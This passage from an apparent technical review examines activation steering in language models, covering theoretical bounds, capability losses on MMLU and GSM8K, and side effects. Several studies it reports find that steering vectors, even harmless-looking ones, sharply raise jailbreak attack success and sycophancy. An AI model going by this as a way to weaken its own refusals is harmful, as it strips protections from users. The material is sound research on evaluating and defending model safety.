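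An invented example shows why the gain and the loss grow at different rates. Suppose a model answers many two-choice questions and gives each correct answer a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A small random push multiplies these odds by 1.65 on half of the questions and divides them by 1.65 on the other half. The probability becomes 86.8% or 70.8%, which averages 78.8%. The improvements nearly cancel the losses, so the average falls by only 1.2 points. A push twice as large multiplies or divides the odds by 2.72, and the average falls by 4.4 points to 75.6%, a loss almost four times as large. On questions about the targeted behaviour, every push goes in the same direction, so doubling a small push roughly doubles the gain.

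### The two bounds

Wolf and colleagues measure behaviour as the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one, which gives a number $B$ between −1 and 1. Their first theorem sets a minimum for it:

$$B(r) \ge \tanh(\Delta\lambda\, r + \operatorname{artanh} B_0)$$

- $r$ is the steering strength, which earlier formulas called $\alpha$.
- $B_0$ is the behaviour without steering.
- $\lambda$ is how far the final hidden state moves per unit of steering strength.
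- $\Delta$ is the smallest gap that one unit of this movement opens between the score of a good answer and that of a bad one.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and artanh is its inverse. The curve is nearly straight in the middle, so the minimum rises roughly linearly at first unless the model starts very close to −1.

The second theorem sets a maximum for the probability $P$ of a correct answer to an unrelated question:

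$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\alpha\,(1-\epsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda\sigma\beta)^2 r^2\right)}$$

- $P_0$ is the probability of a correct answer without steering.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random change in a token's score per unit of movement.
- $\beta$ depends on the question and reflects how far, on average, the noise moves wrong answers above or below the correct one, in units of $\sigma$.
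- $\epsilon$ is the share of probability on tokens that the analysis ignores, since it covers only the $T$ most probable ones.
- $\alpha$ measures how evenly the noise splits the wrong answers between those that gain on the correct answer and those that fall behind it.

The strength appears in this formula only as $r^2$, so at small strengths the maximum falls roughly quadratically.

The example model has $B_0 = -0.5$, $\Delta\lambda = 0.5$, $P_0 = 0.8$ and $\lambda\sigma\beta = 0.33$, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$ for simplicity. The table also shows two corrected versions, explained below.

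| Strength | Behaviour, at least | Behaviour, with $\Delta\lambda/2$ | Accuracy, at most | Accuracy, with $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.29 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

In the uncorrected version, increasing the steering strength from 0 to 2.5 raises the behaviour bound by 1.1, more than half of the full range, and lowers the accuracy bound by 5 points. Increasing it from 2.5 to 10 raises the behaviour bound by only another 0.4 and lowers the accuracy bound by another 37 points. Wolf and colleagues conclude that moderate steering can be efficient.

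However, the published statement of the first theorem mistakenly has $\Delta\lambda$ where its proof gives $\Delta\lambda/2$. The odds show that the proof is right. A behaviour of −0.5 means 25% good answers and 75% bad ones, or odds of 1 to 3. At a strength of 2.5, steering multiplies these odds by at least $e^{1.25}$, or about 3.5. The guaranteed odds are therefore about 3.5 to 3, which corresponds to a behaviour of 0.08, not the 0.60 given by the published statement. The curve has the same shape, but steering needs twice the strength to guarantee the same improvement.

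The value $\alpha = 1$ is also an idealisation, because $\alpha$ can be at most 0.5 by definition. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the accuracy bound starts at 0.89, above the model's actual accuracy of 0.80, and falls below 0.80 only at a strength of about 4.3.

The second bound does not hold for every question, either. Its proof fails if the noise moves the correct answer above or below all the wrong ones. The probability of this is $2/T$, which is 20% with ten candidate tokens and 50% on a question with four options. Very strong steering makes the model choose whichever answer the noise raises most. With four options, that answer is correct a quarter of the time, so average accuracy approaches chance rather than zero.

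### Tests on Llama 2

The team tested the theory on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base version towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat version, which already had safety training, towards harmful and racist ones. They built each vector from 128 pairs of texts and scored behaviour on 100 requests or statements at each steering strength. To measure capability, they took 100 questions from each of three MMLU subjects (international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science) and averaged the probability the model assigned to the correct letter.

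Behaviour followed an S-shaped curve in all four cases, and a strength of 2.5 changed it substantially. The probability of a correct answer peaked near zero strength and fell along a rough parabola on both sides, but the loss at 2.5 was modest. Scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, also peaked near zero.

Wolf and colleagues tested the noise assumption. For each exam question, they took the ten most probable tokens, which usually account for over 90% of the probability, and measured how much steering changed each token's score relative to the correct answer's. The changes roughly followed a normal distribution, and their standard deviation grew in proportion to the steering strength. Steering therefore helped the correct answer on some questions and hurt it on others, as the theory requires.

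The numbers agree less well than the shapes of the curves. The accuracy curves fit best with $\lambda\sigma\beta$ between 0.33 and 0.66, while direct measurements of the noise gave 0.1 to 0.4. Because the loss depends on the square of this number, doubling it makes the predicted loss about four times as large. For $\Delta\lambda$, the behaviour curves gave 0.5 to 3 and the direct measurements 0.1 to 0.4. Correcting the error in the first theorem would double the fitted values and widen this gap. The team attributes the difference to their direct method, which estimates one value for the whole range of strengths, although most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrow part of that range.

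### What the theorems leave open

The second theorem sets only an upper limit on accuracy, so it cannot prove that gentle steering is nearly harmless. A model whose accuracy dropped to zero at the slightest steering would still satisfy it. The theorem also cannot prove that gentle steering does any damage, because with a realistic $\alpha$ the limit starts above the model's actual accuracy. The claim that gentle steering does little damage rests on the experiments, and on the argument that gains and losses cancel out if the noise really is random.

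Wolf and colleagues deduce from their first theorem that strong enough steering produces an aligned answer to any adversarial prompt. Developers have not achieved this in practice. In Stickland's experiments on the smaller Llama 2, most of the second set of attacks still succeeded under steering strong enough to damage ordinary replies. The theorem's guarantee requires steering to separate all good answers from all bad ones. When Wolf's team relaxed this requirement to allow a few misplaced answers, the guarantee held only up to a limited steering strength.

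O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B at a series of values, and their results offer a rough independent check on how the loss grows with the size of the push. Such a feature is usually inactive on exam questions, so the clamp value is roughly proportional to the size of the push. The fourth column shows the MMLU loss predicted from the loss at a clamp of 1, assuming that the loss grows with the square of the clamp value.

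| Clamp | MMLU | MMLU loss | Quadratic prediction | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | – | – | 78.9% |
| 1 | 66.8% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 83.9% |
| 2 | 63.4% | 4.6 | 4.4 | 76.6% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 14.8 | 10.0 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 27.9 | 17.8 | 0.4% |

The drop in MMLU score is close to quadratic up to a clamp of 2 and then grows faster, whereas in Wolf's formula the growth slows at high strengths. The formula is an upper bound on performance, so the steeper drop does not contradict it, but the steeper drop does suggest that random noise is only part of the explanation.

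The GSM8K results fit the theory less well. The score first rises by five points and then drops from 77% to 7% between clamps of 2 and 3. Errors that accumulate over several steps could explain some of this drop. Wolf and colleagues allow for such errors by multiplying the bounds for each token in a longer answer.

### Unfamiliar hidden states

Stickland's team pointed to the unfamiliar hidden states that steering creates. Later layers were trained on the hidden states that real text produces, so they may process unfamiliar ones badly.

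*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) formalises this idea by proving that, for realistic models, a steered hidden state almost surely matches none that any prompt could produce. This is true however weak the steering is, and weak steering often does almost no harm, so being unreachable by a prompt cannot alone explain the damage. If unfamiliarity matters, the distance from familiar hidden states must matter too.

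Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, based a theory on that distance. They suppose that hidden states from ordinary text lie on or near a manifold, a small region of the space, and that later layers become less reliable as a hidden state moves away from it. To distinguish damage from a change in behaviour, they looked at the probabilities of two sensible replies, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. If steering only changed the balance between the two reviews, their total probability would stay the same. A fall in the total means that some probability has moved to other replies, such as incoherent ones.

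They modelled the decline with the function

$$D(r) = \left(1 + \frac{(r - r_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $r_0$ is the strength at which the steered hidden state meets the familiar region, and $L$ and $p$ set how quickly reliability falls beyond it. They fitted separate values for positive and negative strengths. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the resulting curves explained over 95% of the variation in most cases. The pattern was similar for steering vectors, LoRA and direct changes to a few weights, when the team scaled each change up or down. A common cause could therefore lie behind some of the losses from both steering and retraining.

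The close fit is weaker evidence for the cause than it seems. The curve has several adjustable numbers, and it relates the decline to steering strength rather than to a measured distance from the familiar region. Near its peak, the curve also resembles a parabola like Wolf's, as any smooth curve would, so a quadratic loss at small strengths fits both theories and many others. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they mostly tested attributes such as sentiment and style, and did little testing of complex reasoning.

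*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides more direct support. It compared steering a model from one concept to another along a straight line with steering along a fitted curve. In one task, the model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If the model represents the days as a ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would cut across the middle, where there is no day. Straight-line steering produced outputs far from the model's normal ones, while steering along the curve kept them close to normal. However, the tasks were simple and the concepts had an obvious order, which a behaviour like refusal lacks.

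A model can also break down without any unfamiliar hidden states. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed a simplified model in which one linear step turns the hidden state into token scores, so there are no later layers for an unfamiliar state to disrupt. As steering gets stronger, most words linked to the target concept become more probable, then less probable because the words most strongly linked to it overtake them. Eventually, a few words have nearly all the probability. This could explain why steered models repeat themselves, as SmolLM3 did with carrots. The strength at which a word's probability peaks also depends on the preceding text, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too high for another. The theory makes unrealistic assumptions, for example that each concept is a separate set of words, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues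 confirmed its main predictions on eleven language models.

### Concepts that share directions

As in the earlier example of the refusal and fractions features, pushing along one direction also changes any others that overlap with it. Duan approximates the effect of steering with a feature $f$ on a later feature $j$ as

$$\Delta u_j \approx r\, g_j^\top d_f$$

where $r$ is the strength, $d_f$ is the direction of the feature being steered, and $g_j$ is the direction of change in the hidden state to which feature $j$ responds most. If the two directions are perpendicular, the product is zero and feature $j$ stays the same. Otherwise it changes in proportion to the strength. This differs from Wolf's noise, because the change has the same sign whenever $g_j$ stays roughly constant from one text to the next.

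O'Brien's team found some evidence of such overlap. They multiplied the refusal feature's existing value on each text in Phi-3 Mini, instead of clamping it. Multiplying by 100 lowered the MMLU score by one point, but multiplying by 500 lowered it to 1.8%. The feature must therefore have had small nonzero values on ordinary exam questions, since multiplying zero would have changed nothing. A score so far below guessing means that the model mostly failed to give a valid answer. The evidence is limited, because a factor of 500 is extreme and a tiny value may play no role in answering the question.

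Some of the overlap may come from how researchers construct a vector rather than from the behaviour itself. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites a result by Venkatesh and Kurapath that different vectors at one layer can have the same effect on a behaviour, at least for small pushes. A vector that produces the right behaviour could therefore include parts that don't affect that behaviour but disturb other abilities.

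### Is safety itself the problem?

Models might need some of the same internal mechanisms for refusing and for reasoning. If so, making a model safer would inevitably make it less capable. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by steering Phi-3 Mini with a feature for Western philosophy, which they had found in the same way as the refusal feature.

The philosophy feature lowered benchmark scores at least as much as the refusal feature did. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the steered model said that Alan Turing had created them. When asked about cancelling a mobile subscription, it brought up Kant's idea of the self. The feature also made the model less cautious. In a sample of requests, it refused 34% of the unsafe ones, down from 58%.

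Steering Phi-3 Mini with a philosophy feature, which has no obvious connection with refusal, made the model both less safe and less capable. This is good evidence that the damage came from the steering method and not from safety itself. The test covers only one alternative feature in one model, so it does not rule out some real overlap between refusal and reasoning.

The team also ruled out the autoencoder as the main cause of the damage. When they replaced the hidden states with the autoencoder's approximation without steering, MMLU scores fell by 2.3 points and GSM8K scores rose by 3.2. They describe their findings as purely observational and say they do not know why amplifying one feature has such wide effects.

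### Predicting side effects

If overlapping directions cause much of the damage, it should be possible to predict some side effects from their geometry before steering the model. Duan's predictions for single features partly confirm this. The best predictor in GPT-2 small was how crowded the space around a feature's direction was, while in Pythia-70M it was how broadly the direction affected the scores of different tokens. Choosing features predicted to cause little disturbance clearly reduced it in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, but only partly in Gemma 2 2B and not reliably in Pythia-70M. With a larger autoencoder for Llama, the predictions still worked, but choosing features by them reduced disturbance less reliably. Overlap therefore seems to cause side effects, though no single measure of it predicts them well in every model.

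Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied whole behaviours instead. They listed 67, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, and built steering vectors for them in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. About 50 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The team applied each of these at five strengths, all low enough that the text didn't break down, and had another model score every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They used the scores, from about 128,000 replies per model, to make a table of how steering each behaviour affects the others.

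Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in a random direction changed the scores by only about 0.007. A single contrast between elaborate and terse replies accounted for about 64% of the variation in the table, so steering towards initiative, for example, also tended to bring longer explanations. Reply length itself accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects.

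Researchers often check for side effects by measuring the angle between two steering vectors, but even the best version of this method explained only 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the angle between two vectors is the same in both directions, while their effects on each other's behaviours can be opposite. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A vector's angle to the refusal vector did not predict its effect on refusal either, so a vector that looks unrelated to safety may still weaken it.

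Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by estimating what happens to a push on its way through the model. From ordinary, unsteered replies, they learned a matrix $W$ that predicts a later hidden state from an earlier one, and for each behaviour $j$ a direction $q_j$ that detects it in the later state. The predicted effect of steering with vector $v_i$ is then

$$\hat M_{ij} = q_j^\top W v_i$$

Because the formula uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a detector for the other, it can predict a different effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B than of steering B on A. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting size, which depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changed under any steering. All these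 results rely on scores from a language model. A second model's scores matched them closely, but blind human ratings reproduced the order on only four of 15 main behaviours.

### Are the side effects really random?

Predictable side effects are compatible with Wolf's assumption of random noise. Wolf assumes only that steering's effect on an unrelated question does not depend on which answer is correct. A vector could make every reply longer and still be as likely to push the model toward a wrong date as toward the right one. Ong and colleagues measured the style and conduct of replies, not their accuracy on exams.

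A consistent bias can also look like noise in Wolf's check. For example, the steered Phi-3 Mini's bias towards answer C helps on questions where C is correct and hurts on the rest. The correct answers are spread almost evenly across the letters, so the changes in the wrong answers' scores relative to the correct one average about zero over the whole exam, as they would with random noise. Shuffling the answer options and asking each question again would distinguish bias from noise.

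The assumption is weakest where a side effect changes accuracy. If steering makes a model terser, its replies leave out reasoning steps and its GSM8K score will tend to fall, and there is no reason for gains and losses to cancel. The near-zero effect of random directions also counts against the assumption, because it suggests that steering vectors line up with things the model uses. Comparing random and real steering vectors of equal length on MMLU and GSM8K would test whether this also holds for exam accuracy.

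The benefit of steering gently depends on how the damage grows with steering strength. In Wolf's theory, halving an already small strength halves the gain but cuts the loss in capability to a quarter. Ong and colleagues found that side effects on other behaviours grew almost linearly with strength. In that case, halving the strength roughly halves both the gain and the side effects, so the ratio between them barely changes.

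## Why do some studies find almost no cost?

Some of these studies used weak steering, and some used tests that would have missed much of the damage. But a few changed a model's behaviour substantially and still found exam and arithmetic scores close to normal, so steering does not always lower such scores. Several of those models did get worse in other ways, usually by becoming less resistant to attacks.

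### Four studies that found little loss

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate hidden states instead of adding a vector to them. They choose a plane within the space of hidden states, defined by a refusal direction and a second direction that reflects how the refusal direction changes from layer to layer. If $h_P$ is the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies in this plane, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 within it, rotating to an angle $\theta$ gives

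$$h' = h - h_P + \lVert h_P \rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

A hidden state with components of 3 along $b_1$ and 4 along $b_2$ has a length of 5 in the plane. Rotating it to 0° gives components of 5 and 0, and rotating it to 90° gives 0 and 5. A rotation keeps the hidden state's length and changes nothing outside the plane, whereas a long added vector can outweigh the rest of the hidden state.

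The pair tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at 10° steps around the circle. As the angle changed, the models went from refusing harmful requests to answering them and back again, though Gemma 2 9B responded only weakly. Scores on six short benchmarks, including 100-question versions of MMLU and GSM8K, mostly stayed near the unsteered level and sometimes rose above it. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores fell on every benchmark between 160° and 280°. With only 100 questions per test, a loss of a few points could easily be missed.

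Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built steering vectors for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The vectors changed models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values, roughly in proportion to the steering strength. The team also measured 11 models' MMLU accuracy on the same 2,000 questions. Within the team's working range of strengths, no model lost more than 2.25 points, and nine lost less than one.

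Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, used Panickssery's method to steer six models towards or away from nine behaviours, such as sycophancy and self-awareness. For three of the nine, they measured accuracy at steering strengths of −1.5 and 1.5 on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They describe performance as virtually unchanged, with changes typically below 5%.

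*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026), the broadest of the four studies, compared five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When the goal was to reduce over-refusal, one of several the study tested, MMLU accuracy changed by between −8 and +3 points in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method, with an average loss of about 2 points. GSM8K accuracy changed by between −4 and +7 points. In the remaining combination, a vector trained directly on example replies lowered Qwen 7B's accuracy from 62% to 33% on MMLU and from 19% to 2% on GSM8K.

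### How hard did they steer?

Gentle steering explains much of the result on moral concerns. Yu's team measured strength as a fraction of the typical length of a hidden state at the same layer:

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha}{\bar r}$$

The working range ends at $\rho = 0.2$, where the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical hidden state. Yu and colleagues chose that limit to preserve capability, which partly explains why the losses within it are small. At twice that strength, base Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.2 points and base Mistral 7B lost 4.65. Yu's team also changed only one hidden state per question, in a single layer at the last token of the prompt. Stickland's team, which found large losses in Llama 2, steered every token in 21 layers while the model wrote long replies.

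Gentle steering explains the over-refusal results less well. With a vector made from averages, Llama 3.2 3B answered 100% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, up from 68%, and its MMLU and GSM8K scores each rose by a point. One possible reason is that this vector pushed the model towards answering, which it already does on exam questions. O'Brien's and Stickland's teams pushed their models towards refusing, which is unusual on such questions and may take the hidden states further from those the models normally produce.

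Vu and Nguyen kept scores steady in both directions, but the version of their method that they ran on the benchmarks rotates a hidden state only if it already points towards refusal. Hidden states for harmless requests mostly point the other way, so the method probably left many of the states in each exam question unchanged. Without this safeguard, the two 3B models often wrote incoherent text across a wide range of rotation angles.

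### Larger and newer models

The models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle even without the safeguard. This fits Braun's finding that larger models still wrote coherent summaries at strengths that badly damaged small models. In the moral study, the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, both instruction-tuned, changed by at most 0.4 points even at twice the working range.

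The results from Li's team also suggest that older models lose more accuracy when steered. Llama 2 7B had a clear loss that doesn't show in the average. It scored 59.6% on MMLU without steering and lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points in all six steered runs. The largest loss was about a quarter of its margin over random guessing. Qwen2.5 32B lost about 1.5 points in every run. Larger models don't always lose less, though. Auto Steer lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B by 12 points.

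Yu and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models lose less capability than base models when steered. That was true in three of their four pairs, but in those three they steered the instruction-tuned version at a much earlier layer, which may explain the difference. In the fourth pair, Llama 3.1 8B, they steered both versions at layer 14, and the instruction-tuned one lost more, up to 2.85 points compared with 0.65.

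The choice of model doesn't fully explain why the studies found different losses, because several used the same model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows their MMLU results. Where a study tried several settings, the table gives the largest loss it found, except that the Auto Steer figure is an average over 14 requests.

| Intervention on Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU before | Loss in points |
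|---|---|---|
| Moral vectors, working range | 62.9% | 0.6 |
| Moral vectors, up to twice that range | 62.9% | 2.9 |
| Ten moral features at once, working range | 65.2% | 3.5 |
| Five methods against over-refusal | 55% | 8 |
| Refusal feature clamped at 2.5 | 68.0% | 8.9 |
| Auto Steer, default strength | 64.1% | 17.8 |

For one model, the loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly half of its lead over random guessing, depending largely on the intervention. The unsteered scores also differ by 13 points, more than most of the losses, so the results depend heavily on how each team runs the test.

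O'Brien's team presented its 8.9-point loss as a serious drawback, while Goyal and Daumé counted their 8-point loss as statistically insignificant and wrote that models largely kept their abilities. With 500 questions per test, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 6 points only one time in 20, so the 8-point loss may well be real. It came from the same trained-vector method that ruined Qwen 7B's scores. Three of the other four methods barely changed Llama's MMLU score or slightly raised it.

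### Damage the tests can miss

MMLU usually involves no writing, so it can miss damage to a model's replies. For example, when Goyal and Daumé trained Qwen 7B to rely more on the text a user supplies, one method raised the perplexity of the model's replies to ordinary requests from 3.8 to 14.8, even though its MMLU score rose by a point.

A test also cannot show a loss if the model's score is already near or below chance. In the study by Li and colleagues, Gemma 7B scored 22.0% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, and it scored exactly 22.0% in every steered run. In the moral study, one instruction-tuned Qwen3 model started at 26.45%, although its base version scored 76.25% on the same kind of test. Excluding it leaves ten models instead of 11 as evidence of a small loss. Gemma 2 2B scored zero on GSM8K before any steering because it did not follow the required answer format. With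 more lenient grading, Goyal and Daumé still found no clear effect of steering.

Some of the figures from Li's team look unreliable for other reasons. All four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA score in every run, to a tenth of a point, which suggests that the steering may not have been active during that test. In one steered run, Qwen 7B's MMLU score rose by 12.3 points from 46.1%. That starting score was far below the 70.4% that Yu and colleagues measured for the same model, so the steering may have changed the model's answer format rather than its knowledge.

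Perplexity can also be misleading. Macocco's team found that repetitive text can score as fluent. Under plain rotation, Llama 3.2 3B often wrote incoherently, with refusal phrases in various languages, yet the perplexity of its output stayed fairly close to normal. When Vu and Nguyen rotated models towards answering harmful requests, perplexity fell below the unsteered level, so a less safe model looked more fluent. A model that keeps repeating a stock refusal can also score well, so Goyal and Daumé measured perplexity only on replies to neutral requests.

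These blind spots do not explain the GSM8K results, because solving a GSM8K problem requires a model to write several correct steps. Both Llama models scored slightly higher on GSM8K with each of the five methods for reducing over-refusal than without steering. This is the best evidence that steering can change a behaviour without harming reasoning. But the unsteered scores were low, at 45% for Llama 3.1 8B compared with the 78.9% that O'Brien's team measured, so formatting errors may have hidden some effects.

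### Choosing the setting

A study can also find little damage because it tests only well-chosen settings. The rotation and moral studies mostly avoid this problem, because Vu and Nguyen plotted all 36 angles and Yu and colleagues published the losses at strengths beyond their working range.

Goyal and Daumé tuned the strength and position of each vector. They compared the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered with the share of truly harmful requests that it answered, and kept the setting where the first exceeded the second by the most. They didn't select for exam scores, but they would have been unlikely to choose a strength that made the model answer everything or damaged it badly.

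*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) selected more directly for low damage by discarding any setting that changed a model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary requests. Without this filter, steering worked at least as well on two of the three targets, but the side effects often more than doubled.

Such tuning is legitimate, since a developer would also look for a good setting before releasing a model. These studies therefore estimate the loss from carefully tuned steering, while a study that runs a tool at its default strength estimates the loss an inattentive user would get.

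### Three kinds of specificity

Even a perfect measure of general capability would leave out other unwanted changes. Goyal and Daumé therefore divide specificity into three kinds and list which of them 12 earlier papers on steering had measured:

| Kind | What should stay the same | Example when reducing over-refusal | Earlier papers that measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K | 8 of 12 |
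| Control | Closely related behaviour | Refusing plainly harmful requests | 2 of 12 |
| Robust | That related behaviour under changed conditions | Refusing harmful requests during an attack | 0 of 12 |

Eight of the twelve papers measured general specificity. Five of these checked only whether the text was coherent, and three checked only benchmark performance. The other four papers measured neither. Braun and colleagues' 2024 complaint about missing measurements was therefore fair for this small sample, even though most of the papers had checked something.

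For each kind, the pair subtract the unsteered score from the steered one. They also set up every method to preserve refusals of harmful requests, for example by including such refusals among the texts used to make the vector. This makes it harder for their test to show that steering has hidden side effects, because the setup already guards against the most obvious one, the loss of those refusals.

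### Less safety at the same exam score

That help worked only when nobody attacked the model. With one of the five methods, Llama 3.1 8B answered 93% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, up from 84%. It lost one point on MMLU and gained two on GSM8K. Its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell from 97% to 94%, but under attack it fell from 55% to 30%. The method would have looked successful in a study that tested only general and control specificity.

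Safety under attack fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost the most. The methods that most reduced over-refusal were often the ones that most weakened safety. Leaving out the examples of harmful requests made little difference to either result.

Steering models toward the second goal, faithfulness to supplied text, caused a loss unrelated to safety. The steered models were better at using a passage that contradicted what they had learned, and they still answered about as well when given no passage. But they did much worse when the passage was irrelevant. For instance, a model asked who won a basketball championship in 1994 might name the 1996 winner because the passage mentioned it. Accuracy on such questions fell from 46% to between 21% and 25% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 25% to 8% or less in Qwen 7B. Most people would call ignoring irrelevant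 text a general ability, but neither MMLU nor GSM8K tests it.

Steering towards behaviours unrelated to refusal can also weaken or strengthen safety. Li and colleagues found that it raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour and the model. The changes were usually below 15 points when nobody attacked the model. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, while steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them less successful.

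The models that lost the most on MMLU differed from those whose safety changed most. Llama 2 7B lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU, while Qwen 14B lost only up to 3.2. But averaged over all behaviours and strengths, Llama 2's attack success rate changed by 1.5 points without an attack and by 2.8 and 4.9 points under two simple attacks, while Qwen 14B's changed by 3.3, 20.6 and 15.6. Within the Qwen family, the 14B and 32B models changed much more under attack than the 3B model, so larger models may keep their MMLU scores without keeping their safety.

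The team traced these changes to overlap with the refusal direction, computed by comparing hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. Under one attack, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, though each calculation used only nine vectors. When the team removed the overlapping part from each vector, the changes in attack success typically shrank by 15 to 25%. The overlap therefore contributes to the effect, but most of the effect has another source or returns in later layers.

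Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied vectors that a developer might use to make a product more helpful. One vector made models less likely to refuse, and another made them more likely to write valid JSON. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B, and the share of valid JSON answers rose from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B. But attack success rates rose to more than 80%, and in some cases to nearly 99%, although the team had used only harmless requests to make the vectors. The loss of safety is more surprising for the JSON vector than for the one that reduces refusals. The ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* adds vectors for truthfulness and reasoning, and reports that these also erode safety.

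### Changes in social behaviour

*SteeringSafety* looks for side effects more widely. Siu and colleagues steered three models with five methods to change harmfulness, hallucination or bias, then tested them on 17 datasets. To summarise the side effects, they took the change in score on each of the $n$ datasets outside the target area and computed

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

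where $y_d$ is the score before steering and $y'_d$ the score after it. Squaring gives large changes more weight and counts improvements as well as losses, so this is a measure of unintended change rather than of damage.

Average entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2% whatever the team steered. Social behaviours such as sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong a conversation changed more, and in the worst case a score fell by 76%. Sycophancy and attempts to prolong conversations consistently got worse when the team steered models to answer harmful requests. Steering against one kind of hallucination also shifted political opinions, to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama 3.1 8B.

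The reasoning result comes from only two multiple-choice tests, on which the models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, in no more than 64 tokens. On one of them, GPQA, even Gemma 3 12B scored only 37.9% in the feature experiment described earlier. The smaller models here probably started with scores too low to fall much further. Reasoning may also be more stable than social behaviour, but these tests cannot establish by how much.

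### Which disagreements are real?

The broadest disagreement, over whether steering harms general capability, arises mostly because the studies measured different things. Studies that found large losses tended to steer strongly or grade long replies, while those that found small losses tended to tune the steering or score single-letter answers, so both findings can be true of the same model. Some of the remaining difference is in how the studies describe similar results, such as the two nearly equal losses in Llama 3.1 8B. Steady exam scores are also compatible with weaker safety, since the same studies found both.

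Researchers disagree about the effect of instruction tuning. Yu's team found that it protects a model, but their own Llama pair showed the opposite, and comparing pairs steered at different layers can't settle the question. Researchers also disagree about the refusal direction. Li's team could largely predict a vector's effect on safety from its overlap with that direction, whereas Ong's team found that a vector's angle to their refusal vector did not predict its effect on refusal. The teams built their refusal directions differently, and one measured attack success while the other scored refusals in general, so they would need to run both tests on the same vectors to find out who is right.

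It is also unclear why some strong changes in behaviour leave GSM8K scores intact while others greatly reduce them. Over-refusal fell sharply in Llama 3.2 3B with no measurable loss in arithmetic, but clamping a refusal feature at 3 left Llama 3.1 8B with a GSM8K score of 7%. Differences in scoring cannot explain a gap that large. The direction of steering, towards or away from refusal, might explain it. A team could test this by steering one model in each direction until the refusal rate had changed by the same amount, then comparing the GSM8K scores.

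## Can the cost be avoided?

Much of the capability loss can be avoided, at least on the models and tests that each method's developers chose. Some recent methods change a model's behaviour substantially while keeping its exam and arithmetic scores within a few points of normal. They train the model to tolerate steering, steer only where a request or token seems to need it, or intervene only during training. Few independent tests exist, and their results are less encouraging.

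### Training a model to tolerate steering

Steering produces hidden states that never occurred in a model's training, so Stickland and colleagues trained Llama-2-chat-7b on such states before steering it. Their method, KL-then-steer, trains the model to answer ordinary questions the same way with or without an added steering vector.

To measure the difference between the two, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If the original model gives "Paris" 90% and everything else 10%, and the steered model gives 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.31. Training minimises the average

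$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_v(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

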